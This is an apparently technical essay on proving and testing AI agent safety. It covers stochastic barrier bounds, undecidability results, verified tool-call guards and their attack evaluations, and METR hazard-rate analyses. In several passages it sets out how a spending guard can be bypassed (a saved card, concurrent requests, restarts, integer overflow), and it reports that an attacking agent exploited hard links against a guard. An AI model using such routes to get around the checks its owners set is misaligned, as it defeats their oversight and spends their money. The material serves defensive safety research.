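*Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (Xue, Ong and colleagues, 2025) traces this approach to work by Harold Kushner in 1967. The change turns a claim about all time into a claim about a stated period. The table shows both bounds for B(x₀) = 0.01 and λ = 1.

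| Steps | Bound if B never rises on average | Bound if it may rise by 10⁻⁵ per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 11% |
| 50,000 | 1% | 51% |
| 99,000 | 1% | 100% |
| Unlimited | 1% | None |

An agent that takes one step per second reaches 99,000 steps in 27.5 hours. After that, the weaker bound gives no information at all.

A more refined condition has the same limitation. Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, review a version in which B must tend to shrink when it is large but may still rise by up to β when it is small. If the shrinkage is strong enough, the chance of staying safe for T steps is at least

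(1 − B(x₀))(1 − β)^T.

Apart from the first factor, this is the survival probability of an agent with a constant hazard of β, and it falls to zero as T grows. Chen, Li and Yin explain that researchers moved to bounds for limited periods because infinite-time safety is hard to achieve in most practical systems.

Such bounds can still cover much longer periods than tests can. For the temperature system with Gaussian noise, take B(x) = e^(3(x² − 9)), which is above 1 in every unsafe state. Its expected value after one step is √3 e^(2.25x² − 27), which exceeds B(x) by at most 1.8 × 10⁻¹². If the system starts between −2 and 2, its chance of leaving the safe region within a billion steps is therefore at most about 0.18%. By the rule of three, supporting the same claim with tests alone would take about 1.7 trillion steps without a failure. The true rate of leaving is about 275 times lower than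 the bound allows, and the bound becomes useless after roughly 560 billion steps.

Xue and colleagues also study certificates that prove a system cannot remain safe indefinitely, which a clean test record could not show. Suppose a function v can never exceed M, but its expected value rises by at least β on every step from a safe state. The system cannot stay safe forever, because the expected value of v would eventually exceed M. Its chance of staying safe for T steps is at most (M − v(x₀))/(βT), which shrinks to zero as T grows.

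### When a random system can stay safe for ever

In the temperature example, the system stayed safe forever only when there was a range of states it could not leave. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, proved that this holds for a broad class of random systems. They call a set of states a "robust invariant set" if the system cannot leave it under any possible disturbance, however unlikely. Under their assumptions, if the safe region contains no such set, the chance of staying safe forever is zero from every starting state.

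The proof begins with the starting state that has the highest chance of staying safe forever. Call this chance m, and suppose it is above zero. The chance from any state is the average of the chances from its possible next states, counting unsafe states as zero. No state has a chance above m, so the average can equal m only if the next state almost always has a chance of m too. The same is true of every later state, so a system that starts in one of these best states stays among them with probability one. All of these states are safe, so m must be 1.

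"With probability one" still allows exceptions. But if some possible disturbance took the system out of this set, slightly different disturbances would too, and together they would have a probability above zero. That would contradict the previous step, so no possible disturbance can take the system out.

From the best starting state, the chance of staying safe forever is therefore either 100% or zero. In the temperature example, suppose the disturbances can take any value up to a maximum size D. The smallest range that the system cannot leave is |x| ≤ 2D, which fits inside the safe region only if D is at most 1.5. The system is certain to stay safe at D = 1.5 but certain to fail eventually at D = 1.51. The outcome depends on the largest disturbance that could ever occur, and a finite sample may well contain nothing close to it.

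### Adding a finite sample

Wu and colleagues use this result to obtain a guarantee for all time from a finite amount of data. First, without using any data, they compute a robust invariant set S inside the safe region. The certificate for S must hold for every possible disturbance, so a system that enters S stays safe forever. They then use a sample of M disturbances to show that the system will probably reach S from a larger set of starting states without becoming unsafe on the way.

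For the second step they look for a function h that is zero or negative outside the safe region and, from every safe state outside S, grows by at least a factor γ > 1 under each sampled disturbance. Since h cannot exceed some maximum H outside S, it cannot keep growing there. If h starts at β or more and grows this way every time, the system must enter S within

K = ⌊log_γ(H/β)⌋ + 1

steps, where the brackets mean rounding down.

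The sample shows only that h grows under the M disturbances in it. A result from optimisation theory extends this to new disturbances. If h has m adjustable coefficients and

M ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m),

then with confidence of at least 1 − δ, a new disturbance makes h grow as required with a probability of at least 1 − ε, whatever the current state outside S with h at β or above. The system then enters S within K steps, and stays safe for ever, with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^K. The letters PAC in the title stand for "probably approximately correct", and the "probably" refers to the confidence 1 − δ, which allows for an unlucky sample.

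The guarantee rests on these assumptions:

- The engineer knows the exact rule that turns a state and a disturbance into the next state, and this rule is continuous.
- The disturbances are independent draws from one distribution that never changes. The engineer can sample from it but need not know its shape.
- The engineer knows exactly which disturbances are possible. They form a closed and bounded set, and the disturbances near any point of it have a probability above zero.
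- The safe region is closed and bounded.
- The function h is continuous in the state and linear in its unknown coefficients, as a polynomial is.
- The engineer has found a robust invariant set that is not empty, without using the sample.
- The search for h succeeds, so that at least one starting state has h at β or above.

To carry out the search by computer, Wu and colleagues also assume that polynomials describe the system, the safe region and the set of disturbances.

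One example has two state variables, x and y, and a circular safe region of radius 1. Each step multiplies the distance from the centre, r, by |0.5 + (0.4 + r²)d|, where the disturbance d lies between −1 and 1. In the worst case this factor is 0.9 + r², so the system can move outwards whenever r² is above 0.1. The largest robust invariant set is therefore the disc with r² ≤ 0.1, which covers 10% of the safe region. But disturbances near 1 are extremely rare, since d has a standard deviation of only about 0.07.

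Wu and colleagues set ε to 0.03 and δ to 0.001 and drew 1,528 disturbances for the guarantee, plus a separate sample to prepare the search. The starting states with some guarantee covered 86.9% of the safe region. For a start at (0.45, 0), outside the inner disc, they obtained a 94.09% chance of staying safe forever (0.97², so K = 2). An earlier method for limited periods gives 0.97^T for T steps, or about 5% after 100 steps.

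The 94.09% figure is cautious, because from (0.45, 0) the system enters the inner disc on its first step unless d is above about 0.34, nearly five standard deviations from its average. If K stayed at 2, a sample of about 92,000 disturbances would be enough to raise the bound to 99.9%. That sample size would be the same for a day or for unlimited operation, because the sample only has to cover the few steps before the system enters S. Under the rule of three, the number of tests grows with the length of the deployment.

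The guarantee for the time after that comes entirely from the known rule and the known limit on disturbances. Neither comes from the sample, and whether they match the real world has to be established separately. The method has also been shown only on small systems, the largest with six state variables. The state of a language-model agent includes all the text it has read and written, so an invariant for it has to concern something much simpler, such as the running total in the spending example, and treat every output of the model as a possible disturbance.

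### A guarantee that failed

Proofs about all future time can contain mistakes that are easy to miss. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) gave conditions under which a controller was supposed to keep a randomly disturbed system safe forever with probability one. In one version, a function h is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, and the controller must keep the average rate of change of h at or above −h. Without noise this works, because h then falls no faster than e^(−t), which never reaches zero.

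*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) showed that the guarantee fails with noise. Its counterexample is Brownian motion, a continuous random movement with no tendency in either direction. The safe region is x ≥ 0, and h(x) = x. The condition holds because the average rate of change of h is zero, which is never below −h inside the safe region. Yet the movement is certain to cross zero eventually. If it starts at x = 1 with noise of standard size, it has a 32% chance of crossing by time 1 and a 92% chance by time 100.

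The mistake was in an induction. The proof divided time into intervals that began and ended when h crossed a certain level, and showed that the required property carried over from each interval to the next. It did not show that the intervals together covered all future time. Brownian motion crosses a level infinitely often in the first instant after reaching it, so all the later intervals shrink to that one instant and the induction never gets past it. Similarly, an argument that covers the time up to 1/2, then 3/4, then 7/8 can take infinitely many steps without reaching time 1. Five later papers had used the guarantee, according to So and colleagues.

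They also proved a corrected version, in which the controller's push away from the edge must grow without limit as the system approaches it. If the noise stays the same size near the edge, a push that grows only like 1/√h still leaves some chance of crossing, while one that grows like 1/h prevents crossing if it is strong enough relative to the noise. Real motors have a maximum force, so they cannot keep a system safe for ever with probability one against this kind of noise.

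## What do proofs of permanent safety leave uncovered?

A correct proof of permanent safety can still cover less than it seems to, because it describes a model of the system, which may differ from the system itself. There are also safe programs that a given proof checker can never certify. This limit comes from computability theory, the study of which questions a computer can answer at all.

### A program that breaks a rule only if another one stops

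Any program M can be wrapped in a new program that simulates M without letting it touch any files, then deletes the customer's files if M ever stops. The new program is safe exactly when M runs forever. A checker that could determine whether any given program is safe could therefore also determine whether any given program stops.

Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. Suppose a program D could always predict whether a program stops when given its own text as input. Someone could then write a program G that applies D to its input, then runs forever if D predicts stopping and stops if D predicts running forever. When G is given its own text, it does the opposite of what D predicts, so D is wrong.

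A sound checker, meaning one that never certifies an unsafe program, can still be useful even if it sometimes searches for a certificate forever. But no sound checker can certify every safe program, even with unlimited time. If one could, anyone could find out whether M stops by running M and the checker side by side, because either M would stop or the checker would certify the program built around M.

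*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) shows how to construct a safe program that a given sound checker cannot certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety that the checker would accept, and takes the forbidden action if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, the checker would accept an unsafe program, which a sound checker never does. So the search never ends, and the program is safe but has no certificate. A stronger checker may certify this program, but the same method produces another that the stronger checker cannot certify. These programs need not be long. For four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, the method added fewer than 950 characters to the checker's own code.

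Another of Pérez-Acle's examples uses Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. Nobody had proved it when he wrote in November 2026, and computer searches had found no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸. His program checks the even numbers in turn and takes the forbidden action if it finds an exception, so it is safe exactly when the conjecture is true. It passed every test of up to a million steps. A similar program, based on the false claim that every square is below one million, failed at step 1,001. The Goldbach program is a few lines long and easy to understand, but certifying it as safe would require proving the conjecture.

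### Duties are harder to certify than prohibitions

Watching a program for long enough will reveal a broken prohibition, but it will never reveal a broken duty to do something eventually, as with the order to shut down. Watching also cannot confirm that a program fulfils a duty such as "answer every customer eventually", because a program that has answered every customer so far may ignore the next one. Pérez-Acle proves that reading the code does not remove this difficulty, because no sound checker can certify every program that fulfils the duty, or every program that fails it.

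The same is true of a confidentiality rule that a program's published output must not depend on a secret. Two outputs that match so far may differ later. If one is shorter, the program may have stopped or may only be slower. Pérez-Acle advises rule writers to require something visible, such as publishing a signed statement before acting, because a finite record can confirm that it happened.

### What a time limit changes

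If a rule covers only the first T steps, a checker can run the program for T steps and see whether it breaks the rule. No checker that is always right can be much faster on every program. Pérez-Acle proves this with a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker finishes with enough steps left for the program to act, its prediction is wrong. He wrote such a program against each of eight checkers, and only the checker that simulated every step was right. The ones that failed included one that simulated half the allowed steps and one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction.

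Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a checker could follow a program until it returns to an earlier state. This can be impractical even for tiny memories, since 300 bits have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, reach a similar conclusion about language-model agents. A single step of the model is a limited computation, but an agent that can run code and read the results can compute anything a computer can. If its context, stored values and running time have fixed limits, an algorithm can decide whether the agent is safe, provided that an algorithm can also decide which programs count as dangerous. The problem is still PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory, and no efficient general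 method is known.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, studies whether an agent will always accept correction and shutdown. He proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the chance of a violation is ever above zero. He also states that a randomised algorithm can decide this efficiently for a fixed, moderate number of steps. That claim is too strong if "safe" means that the chance of a violation is exactly zero. For example, an agent could set 200 true-or-false variables at random and break the rule only if they satisfy a certain logical formula. Its chance of a violation is zero exactly when no setting satisfies the formula. Nobody knows a fast general way to check this, and random sampling would almost certainly miss a single solution among 2²⁰⁰ settings.

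Sampling can give statistical evidence, but not proof, that the probability of failure is below a chosen threshold. By the rule of three, a threshold of one in a million requires about three million runs without a failure.

### Proving one agent safe instead of every agent

These theorems are about checkers that must handle every possible program, including programs designed to defeat them, so they do not rule out a proof for a particular agent. Pérez-Acle's simulations suggest that hard cases are rare unless somebody looks for them. He generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6% were unsafe. An eight-step test caught all the unsafe programs with four instructions but missed 30.2% of those with 24. A 32-step test missed 0.2% of the longest programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. But random programs are a poor guide to what agents write, and an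 attacker who can influence an agent's code may produce the hard cases.

Developers can also accept only programs that are easy to check. The Linux kernel, for example, runs an extension written in a format called eBPF only if its verifier can prove that the extension is safe, but the verifier also rejects some safe extensions. Pérez-Acle examined every possible program of a very simple type and found that a rule accepting only programs with no forbidden instruction let through 71.9% of the safe programs with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

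A guard like the one on deletions doesn't need to predict what the agent will do, because it checks each request when the agent makes it. But if the rule is about what a piece of code does, whether a request breaks it is again undecidable. Franco and Gershenson prove that no guard can block every program that behaves like a given dangerous one without also blocking programs that behave differently. A list of approved tools does not solve this if one of them is a Python interpreter, because the agent can pass the dangerous program to it as data.

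### A spending cap that fails although the proof is correct

For the $1,000 spending guard described earlier, let c be the guard's counter, u the total of approved payments that the bank has not yet made, and s the total the bank has paid. The full invariant is

u ≥ 0, s + u = c, and c ≤ 1,000.

The guard approves only positive amounts that keep c within the limit, so u never falls below zero and s can never exceed 1,000.

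Trying to prove this can expose mistakes in the guard. Suppose the programmer forgot to require positive amounts. After spending $1,000, the agent requests a payment of −$500, which lowers the counter to $500. The bank rejects the negative payment, but the guard approves another $500, and total spending reaches $1,500. Anyone attempting the proof would notice that u can fall below zero.

The proof also relies on assumptions about the world, and the next table shows what happens when they are false.

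| Event | False assumption | Guard's counter | Money spent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After spending $1,000 through the guard, the agent pays $400 with a card saved in its web browser | Every payment goes through the guard | $1,000 | $1,400 |
| Two copies of the guard read a counter of $900 at the same moment, and each approves $80 | The guard finishes one request before starting the next | $980 | $1,060 |
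| The guard restarts with its counter at zero, and the agent spends another $1,000 | The counter keeps its value | $1,000 | $2,000 |

In all three cases the mathematics is still correct and the counter never passes $1,000, so the guard's own log shows no violation. In the second row, both copies add $80 to $900 and write $980, so the counter includes only one of the two additions.

A more detailed model would expose two of these problems. If it treats reading and writing the counter as separate steps, the proof fails until the engineer adds a lock. If it includes restarts, the proof fails until the guard saves its counter to disk. The saved card is harder to fix, because no change to the guard can stop a payment that never reaches the guard. Somebody has to find out which cards and accounts the agent can use, and check again whenever the owner adds one. Two agents that each obey their own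 $1,000 cap can also spend $2,000 of a shared budget together. Franco and Gershenson prove more generally that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together.

A proof's assumptions can also become false later. Suppose a proof assumes that nobody will give the agent a new way to pay. If there is a 1% chance each month that somebody does, the assumption has about a 55% chance of holding for five years. The proof has no time limit, but it supports a claim about the real agent only for a limited period.

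### Verified guards for language-model agents

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote a guard in Lean, a programming language whose software can check proofs. They proved that every tool call the guard allows satisfies the formal policy, whatever the history. The policy can refer to past events, for example by requiring that the customer has confirmed this exact exchange. The guard records each approved call before it runs and keeps the record if the outcome is unknown, so a call still in progress counts against any quota. The proof assumes that the guard receives true information about the system, that every consequential call goes through it, and that the formal rules express the written policy correctly.

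Sankar and colleagues tested the guard with five Qwen models on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Forbidden calls that changed something occurred in 28 of 1,390 episodes without the guard and in none with it. The zero follows from the design, because the guard's own rules define which calls count as forbidden. As a more independent measure, a language model judged each episode against the full written policy. It flagged 9.7% of episodes without the guard and 6.5% with the version that explained its refusals to the agent. Some of the remaining flags were the judge's mistakes, and others concerned requirements the formal rules left out. Task success fell from 72.7% to 70.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

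On DTap, a set of attacks on agents, the guard reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. But the agents were only allowed to read data in this test, and their success rate on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The guard also checks only tool calls. In customer service and travel, attacks whose harm lay in the agent's reply still succeeded 30.2% of the time, compared with 41.0% without the guard.

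*Tether*, a 2026 paper by Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, describes a system for agents that run arbitrary commands. The system runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records the command's requests to the operating system, and translates them into abstract actions such as "copy" and "upload". Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory into the report, and runs the same upload command again. The system allows the first upload but blocks the second, because copying the inventory into the report also gives the report the inventory's confidential label.

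Sistla and colleagues proved seven invariants for sequences of abstract actions of any length, including one under which secret data never reaches an outside computer. They tested the translation from real commands to abstract actions but did not prove it correct. In ten tasks, an attacking agent succeeded 40% of the time against the first version and never against the third. One gap the agent exposed involved hard links, which give a single file several names. The proofs could not have revealed this gap because they cover only the abstract actions, not the translation.

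On recorded runs from two coding benchmarks, the system blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly blocked 4.7% of harmless runs. Claude Code's Auto Mode, which uses a language model as the monitor, caught 91.6% of the same attacks and wrongly blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs. Sistla and colleagues had refined their policy on benchmark runs, so it may do worse on new tasks. No such guard could judge about 28% of the runs on one benchmark and 22% on the other, because judging them required understanding the content, for example to tell whether a permitted code change was malicious.

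The formal rules can also misstate what the owner wants. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a language model to turn written policies into rules and found structural defects in 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% of those for a shop. One rule required the agent to authenticate the customer before using any tool, including the tools that perform the authentication. After automatic checks had repaired or removed defective rules, a guard enforcing the rules reduced violations from 66.3% to 2.6% of the airline agent's state-changing calls. In a banking test, the guard blocked every payment to the attacker's account in 288 attack runs. But in eight of those runs, the agent sent the attacker's payment to somebody the customer had paid before, which the policy allowed.

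Yu and colleagues also describe two related systems. CaMeL (2025) separates trusted instructions from untrusted data and controls where the data can go. It reduced successful attacks to zero for some models, but in its main configuration the agent completed 77% of tasks instead of 84%. VeriGuard proves that each piece of policy code meets a formal contract, but a language model supplies the facts that the code checks. If the model gets those facts wrong, the guard can fail even when the proof is correct. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical study of such guards, therefore uses "certified" only for safety relative to fixed judgements or stated assumptions about chance.

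### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed extending proofs from software actions to their effects on the world. It combines a world model that predicts what an AI's output would cause, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the output against the specification. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence by a co-author, argues that tests cannot cover every input and environment, and that powerful AI should meet standards as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants. It adds that outsiders could check a proof without trusting the developer.

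Andrew Dickson disagrees in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He points out that engineers verified software on the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but did not prove that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis he cites attributes around 20% of the risk to software, so eliminating the software risk would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%. He also doubts that anyone will soon model the systems that matter most for AI risk. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, though he welcomes verified software as long as nobody treats it as a substitute for AI safety work.

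The defence is that a world model can be sound without being exact. A model that specifies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can support a proof if the claim is true. The spending guard's proof uses the same idea, since it allows for any request the agent might make. But a loose model is useful only if it still rules something out. A reader commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would build such a model of human psychology. If the model has to allow for every possible reaction to a message, the verifier cannot approve any message.

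People disagree partly about which property to prove. A commenter on Dickson's essay objects that he attacks simulating whole human bodies, when the proposals include narrower goals such as a DNA synthesiser that cannot make pathogens on a given list. That is much easier to specify than a machine that can never make anything harmful, but it gives no protection against a pathogen missing from the list.

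The defence also suggests checking a system's behaviour while it runs and switching to a simpler backup if events don't match the model. Monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the model and monitoring can show when the model is wrong. Another commenter on the same post disagreed, calling this pointless if there really is a guarantee. If the owner of the spending guard compared the counter with every bank and card statement each night, they would find all three failures in the table within about a day of the payments appearing, though only after the agent had overspent.

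Dickson also doubted that AI would make formal verification much easier until it was too late. Later evidence counts against him on writing proofs, since Sistla and colleagues used a language model to help produce the machine-checked proofs of their invariants. The harder problem of building a sound model of people or living bodies remains unsolved.

### What proofs and test episodes each cover

A proof covers every sequence of events that its model allows, with no limit on time. Tests cover the real system, including parts that nobody thought to model, but only for a limited time and only in the situations that arise. A fault can escape both. Suppose the spending guard counts in cents and stores its totals as 32-bit integers, which cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. If the total is $900 and the agent requests $21,474,800, the sum is too large to store. On many computers it wraps around to a negative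 number, which is below the spending limit, so the guard approves the payment. Tests with ordinary amounts would not trigger the fault. A proof that assumes whole numbers have no maximum would miss it too, but an attempted proof using the computer's 32-bit arithmetic would fail and expose it.

| Fault | Does attempting the proof expose it? | Do test episodes expose it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The guard accepts negative amounts | Yes | Only if the agent requests one |
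| Very large amounts wrap around | Only if the model uses the computer's arithmetic | Only if the agent requests one |
| Simultaneous requests overwrite the counter | Only if the model separates reading from writing | Only if two requests overlap |
| A restart resets the counter | Only if the model includes restarts | Only if the test continues after a restart |
| The agent can use another card | No | Only if it uses the card and somebody checks the statement |
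| The agent pays a fraudster $900 | No, because the rule allows it | Only if somebody checks who received the money |

A proof therefore changes which tests are worth running. Once engineers have proved that the guard refuses every request over the limit, they gain little from sending it thousands more of them. They learn more by restarting the guard in the middle of a payment, sending several requests at once, and looking for ways to make payments that bypass the guard.

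The tested parts still limit what anyone can claim about the whole system. Sistla and colleagues proved invariants that hold for any number of abstract actions, but they have only finite evidence that their system translates real commands correctly. If the 344 blocked attacks were independent samples of the attacks the system will face, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the miss rate at about 0.9%, so about nine in a thousand similar attacks could succeed.

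## Does the chance of failure rise or fall during a run?

One-hour test runs support a claim about a 100-hour run only if we know what happens to the hazard after the first hour. The hazard may stay constant, fall if most faults show up early, or rise if small errors build up, as they did in the Patriot's clock.

The Weibull curve covers all three cases. It gives the probability of surviving for a time t as

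S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k).

The scale s stretches or shrinks the curve. The hazard is proportional to t^(k−1), so it falls over time if the shape k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1 and rises if k is above 1. The table compares three invented agents that each have a 99% chance of getting through one hour without a violation.

| Shape | Survival after 1 hour | 10 hours | 100 hours | 1,000 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
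| k = 0.6 (falling hazard) | 99% | 96% | 85% | 53% |
| k = 1 (constant) | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| k = 1.5 (rising) | 99% | 73% | 0.004% | about 0 |

Counting clean one-hour runs cannot distinguish these agents, but the timing of the violations can help. About 66% of first-hour violations come in the first half hour if k is 0.6, 50% if k is 1, and 35% if k is 1.5. At one violation per hundred runs, a tester needs about 10,000 runs to see a hundred violations, and would still know how the chance of failure changes over time only for the first hour.

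Even the agent with the falling hazard is certain to fail eventually, because (t/s)^k grows without limit for any k above zero. Its chance of surviving 10,000 hours is 8%. Evidence of a falling hazard can therefore support a claim of safety over a much longer bounded period, but a claim that the agent will probably never fail requires a hazard that falls faster than in any Weibull model.

### A half-life for AI agents

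Most of the debate about how an agent's chance of failure changes during a run is about METR's data on task time horizons. METR measures how long skilled people take to do each task, then runs each agent on the task several times and records whether it succeeds. Agents succeed less often at tasks that take people longer.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a constant hazard per minute of human working time could explain this decline. Each agent would then have a half-life equal to its 50% time horizon, and doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, and that failing any one of them fails the whole task.

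If the hazard is constant, the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25. Ord considered that close enough, given how noisy the estimates were. He found that a constant hazard fitted the 170 tasks about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more adjustable parameter.

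In a blog post, Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. The leading models had k values between 0.6 and 0.9, and people had a value of about 0.37. The value of k was significantly below 1 for every model, which persuaded Ord to withdraw the constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026. A better fit alone would not have been decisive, since the Weibull curve includes the constant hazard as a special case and can never fit worse.

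The change matters most for high reliability. If an agent has a 50% horizon of five hours, a constant hazard gives it a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 gives about 16 seconds. METR's own curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull curve, but Ord reports that it gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer. According to METR's 2026 note on the limits of time horizons, nobody can fit 99% horizons without much larger and better benchmarks. Each range of task lengths would need about 300 highly diverse tasks, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them.

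### How a mixture of tasks imitates a falling hazard

These analyses treat a curve across many tasks as if it followed one task through time. But METR observes each task only at its full length, so its data do not show how an agent was doing ten minutes into a ten-hour task. Ord had warned in a footnote to his 2025 paper that averaging over easy and hard tasks could make constant hazards look like a falling hazard.

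Suppose half the tasks of each length have a constant hazard of 0.1 per hour and the other half 0.001 per hour. The hard tasks fail early, so the tasks still running are increasingly the easy ones.

| Hours survived | Hard tasks among the survivors | Average hazard per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 0.05 |
| 10 | 27% | 0.028 |
| 20 | 12% | 0.013 |
| 50 | 0.7% | 0.0017 |
| 100 | 0.005% | 0.001 |

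The average hazard falls by a factor of about 30 in the first 50 hours, though no task's hazard changes. For a run picked at random from those that survive that long, the chance of failure in the next ten hours is only 1.4%. But if the owner knows that the run is on a hard task, the chance is still 63%. If the agent finishes and takes on a new task from the same mix, its average hazard returns to 0.05.

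In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Ruiqi Zhao proves that the problem is general. METR's curve has the form

S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β controls how steeply success declines. With a suitable mixture of easy and hard tasks, any within-task shape k from β upwards can produce exactly this curve. If β is 0.8, for example, tasks with falling hazards (k = 0.8), constant hazards (k = 1) or rising hazards (k = 2) can all give the same results. The same holds for a Weibull curve, so Hamilton's values for k are only lower limits on the shape within a task. When Ruiqi Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards but different difficulties, a Weibull fit gave a shape of 0.53, lower than those Hamilton found for the leading models.

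### What a second run of the same task adds

Repeated runs can separate differences between tasks from changes within them. Suppose a task of length t and difficulty z has a success probability of e^(−z(t/s)^k). If two runs are independent, the probability that both succeed is the square of this:

e^(−2z(t/s)^k) = e^(−z(2^(1/k)t/s)^k).

The right-hand side is the success probability of a single run on an equally difficult task that is 2^(1/k) times as long. This holds for every difficulty z. If the mix of difficulties is the same at all lengths, it therefore holds for the average over tasks too:

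P(both runs succeed at length t) = S(2^(1/k)t).

In the mixture above, one run of a ten-hour task succeeds 68% of the time, and two runs both succeed 56% of the time. One run of a 20-hour task also succeeds 56% of the time. That task is twice as long, so 2^(1/k) is 2 and k is 1, which matches the mixture's constant hazards. A matching length of 40 hours would have given a k of 0.5, meaning a falling hazard, and one of about 14 hours would have given a k of 2, meaning a rising hazard.

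Ruiqi Zhao applied this method to two overlapping releases of METR's data, one with 41,629 runs on 170 tasks and the other with 24,008 runs on 228 tasks. No model had a 95% interval for k entirely below 1, which would have been clear evidence of a falling hazard. Many of the intervals were wide, so these results don't rule out a falling hazard.

For the five strongest models in the older release, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the estimates of k ranged from 2.3 to 4.1 and the intervals lay entirely above 1, which points to a rising hazard. The same was true of three of the five models in the newer release that allowed this analysis. A broader analysis of every pair of runs gave the same result for nine of the ten strongest models, but for none of them when it included only tasks that METR had timed people doing. METR relied on experts' estimates of the time needed for the other tasks.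 *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts those tasks at 29% of the total.

The conclusion that hazards rise within tasks depends on several assumptions that METR's data cannot confirm:

- Runs of the same task are independent. If a server fault spoils several runs at once, the task looks harder than it is, which biases the result towards a rising hazard. The five-model result uses only pairs of runs from different batches, which removes faults confined to one batch.
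- The mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length.
- METR's curve has the right mathematical form.
- METR's choice of which tasks to repeat does not distort the mix of difficulties.
- A task that takes a person an hour behaves like the first hour of a longer task.

Random errors in the human times would instead hide a rise. The last assumption on the list is the hardest to defend. Without it, a k above 1 may mean only that long tasks are harder for an agent than one would expect from their human times. Other evidence shows that human time predicts difficulty better for some tasks than for others. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes but increases steadily with length outside that range. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested ten open models on 396 tasks and gave partial credit for unfinished work. In software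 engineering, the average score fell from 0.90 on tasks of up to five minutes to 0.44 on tasks of two hours or more, but in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

So METR's data no longer give a good reason to expect falling hazards, but they do not establish rising ones either.

### Running the same task at several lengths

A better experiment would test the same task at several lengths. Ruiqi Zhao suggests "nested prefixes", in which a short version of a task is the opening part of a longer one. An agent might process the first 50, 100, 200 or 400 invoices from one list, with many runs at each length. The experimenter would shuffle the list between tasks so that later invoices were no harder on average than earlier ones. Planting a mistake in some runs would show whether the agent recovers from errors or makes more of them.

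Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, came close to this by scoring every step of a 400-step bookkeeping task. At each step, the small model Qwen3-8B received a record, added two numbers, updated a counter and reported whether it had seen the record before. It made no counter errors in 8,000 steps across 20 runs. The hazard of a first mistake about repeated records rose from 0.0019 per step before step 200 to 0.011 afterwards. The hazard of mishandling the current record stayed between 0.0037 and 0.0049, although the data could not rule out a doubling. The hazard can therefore rise for one kind of error and stay roughly flat for another within the same run.

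Even this experiment did not hold difficulty constant. Records repeated after 300 steps could appear only after step 300, so the hardest comparisons all came late. For records repeated after 5 or 40 steps, the model missed 7 of 120 before step 200 and 4 of 100 afterwards, which is no sign of a rise. But it wrongly reported 1 of 3,860 new records as repeats in the first half and 39 of 3,740 in the second. Serval could not tell whether that increase came from elapsed time, the length of the text or the number of records to remember.

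A hazard may also spike at certain steps instead of rising or falling steadily. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long puzzles, found that errors were concentrated on a few hard steps. If the hardest step is the 300th, neither a 200-step test nor a smooth curve fitted to its results provides evidence about that step.

### Task failures and safety violations

METR's data cover task failures, not safety violations, and measure a task's length by the time a human needs to complete it. An agent can correct many mistakes before METR scores the result, but it cannot undo a violation. The hazard of a violation could therefore rise during a run while the hazard of task failure falls, or the reverse.

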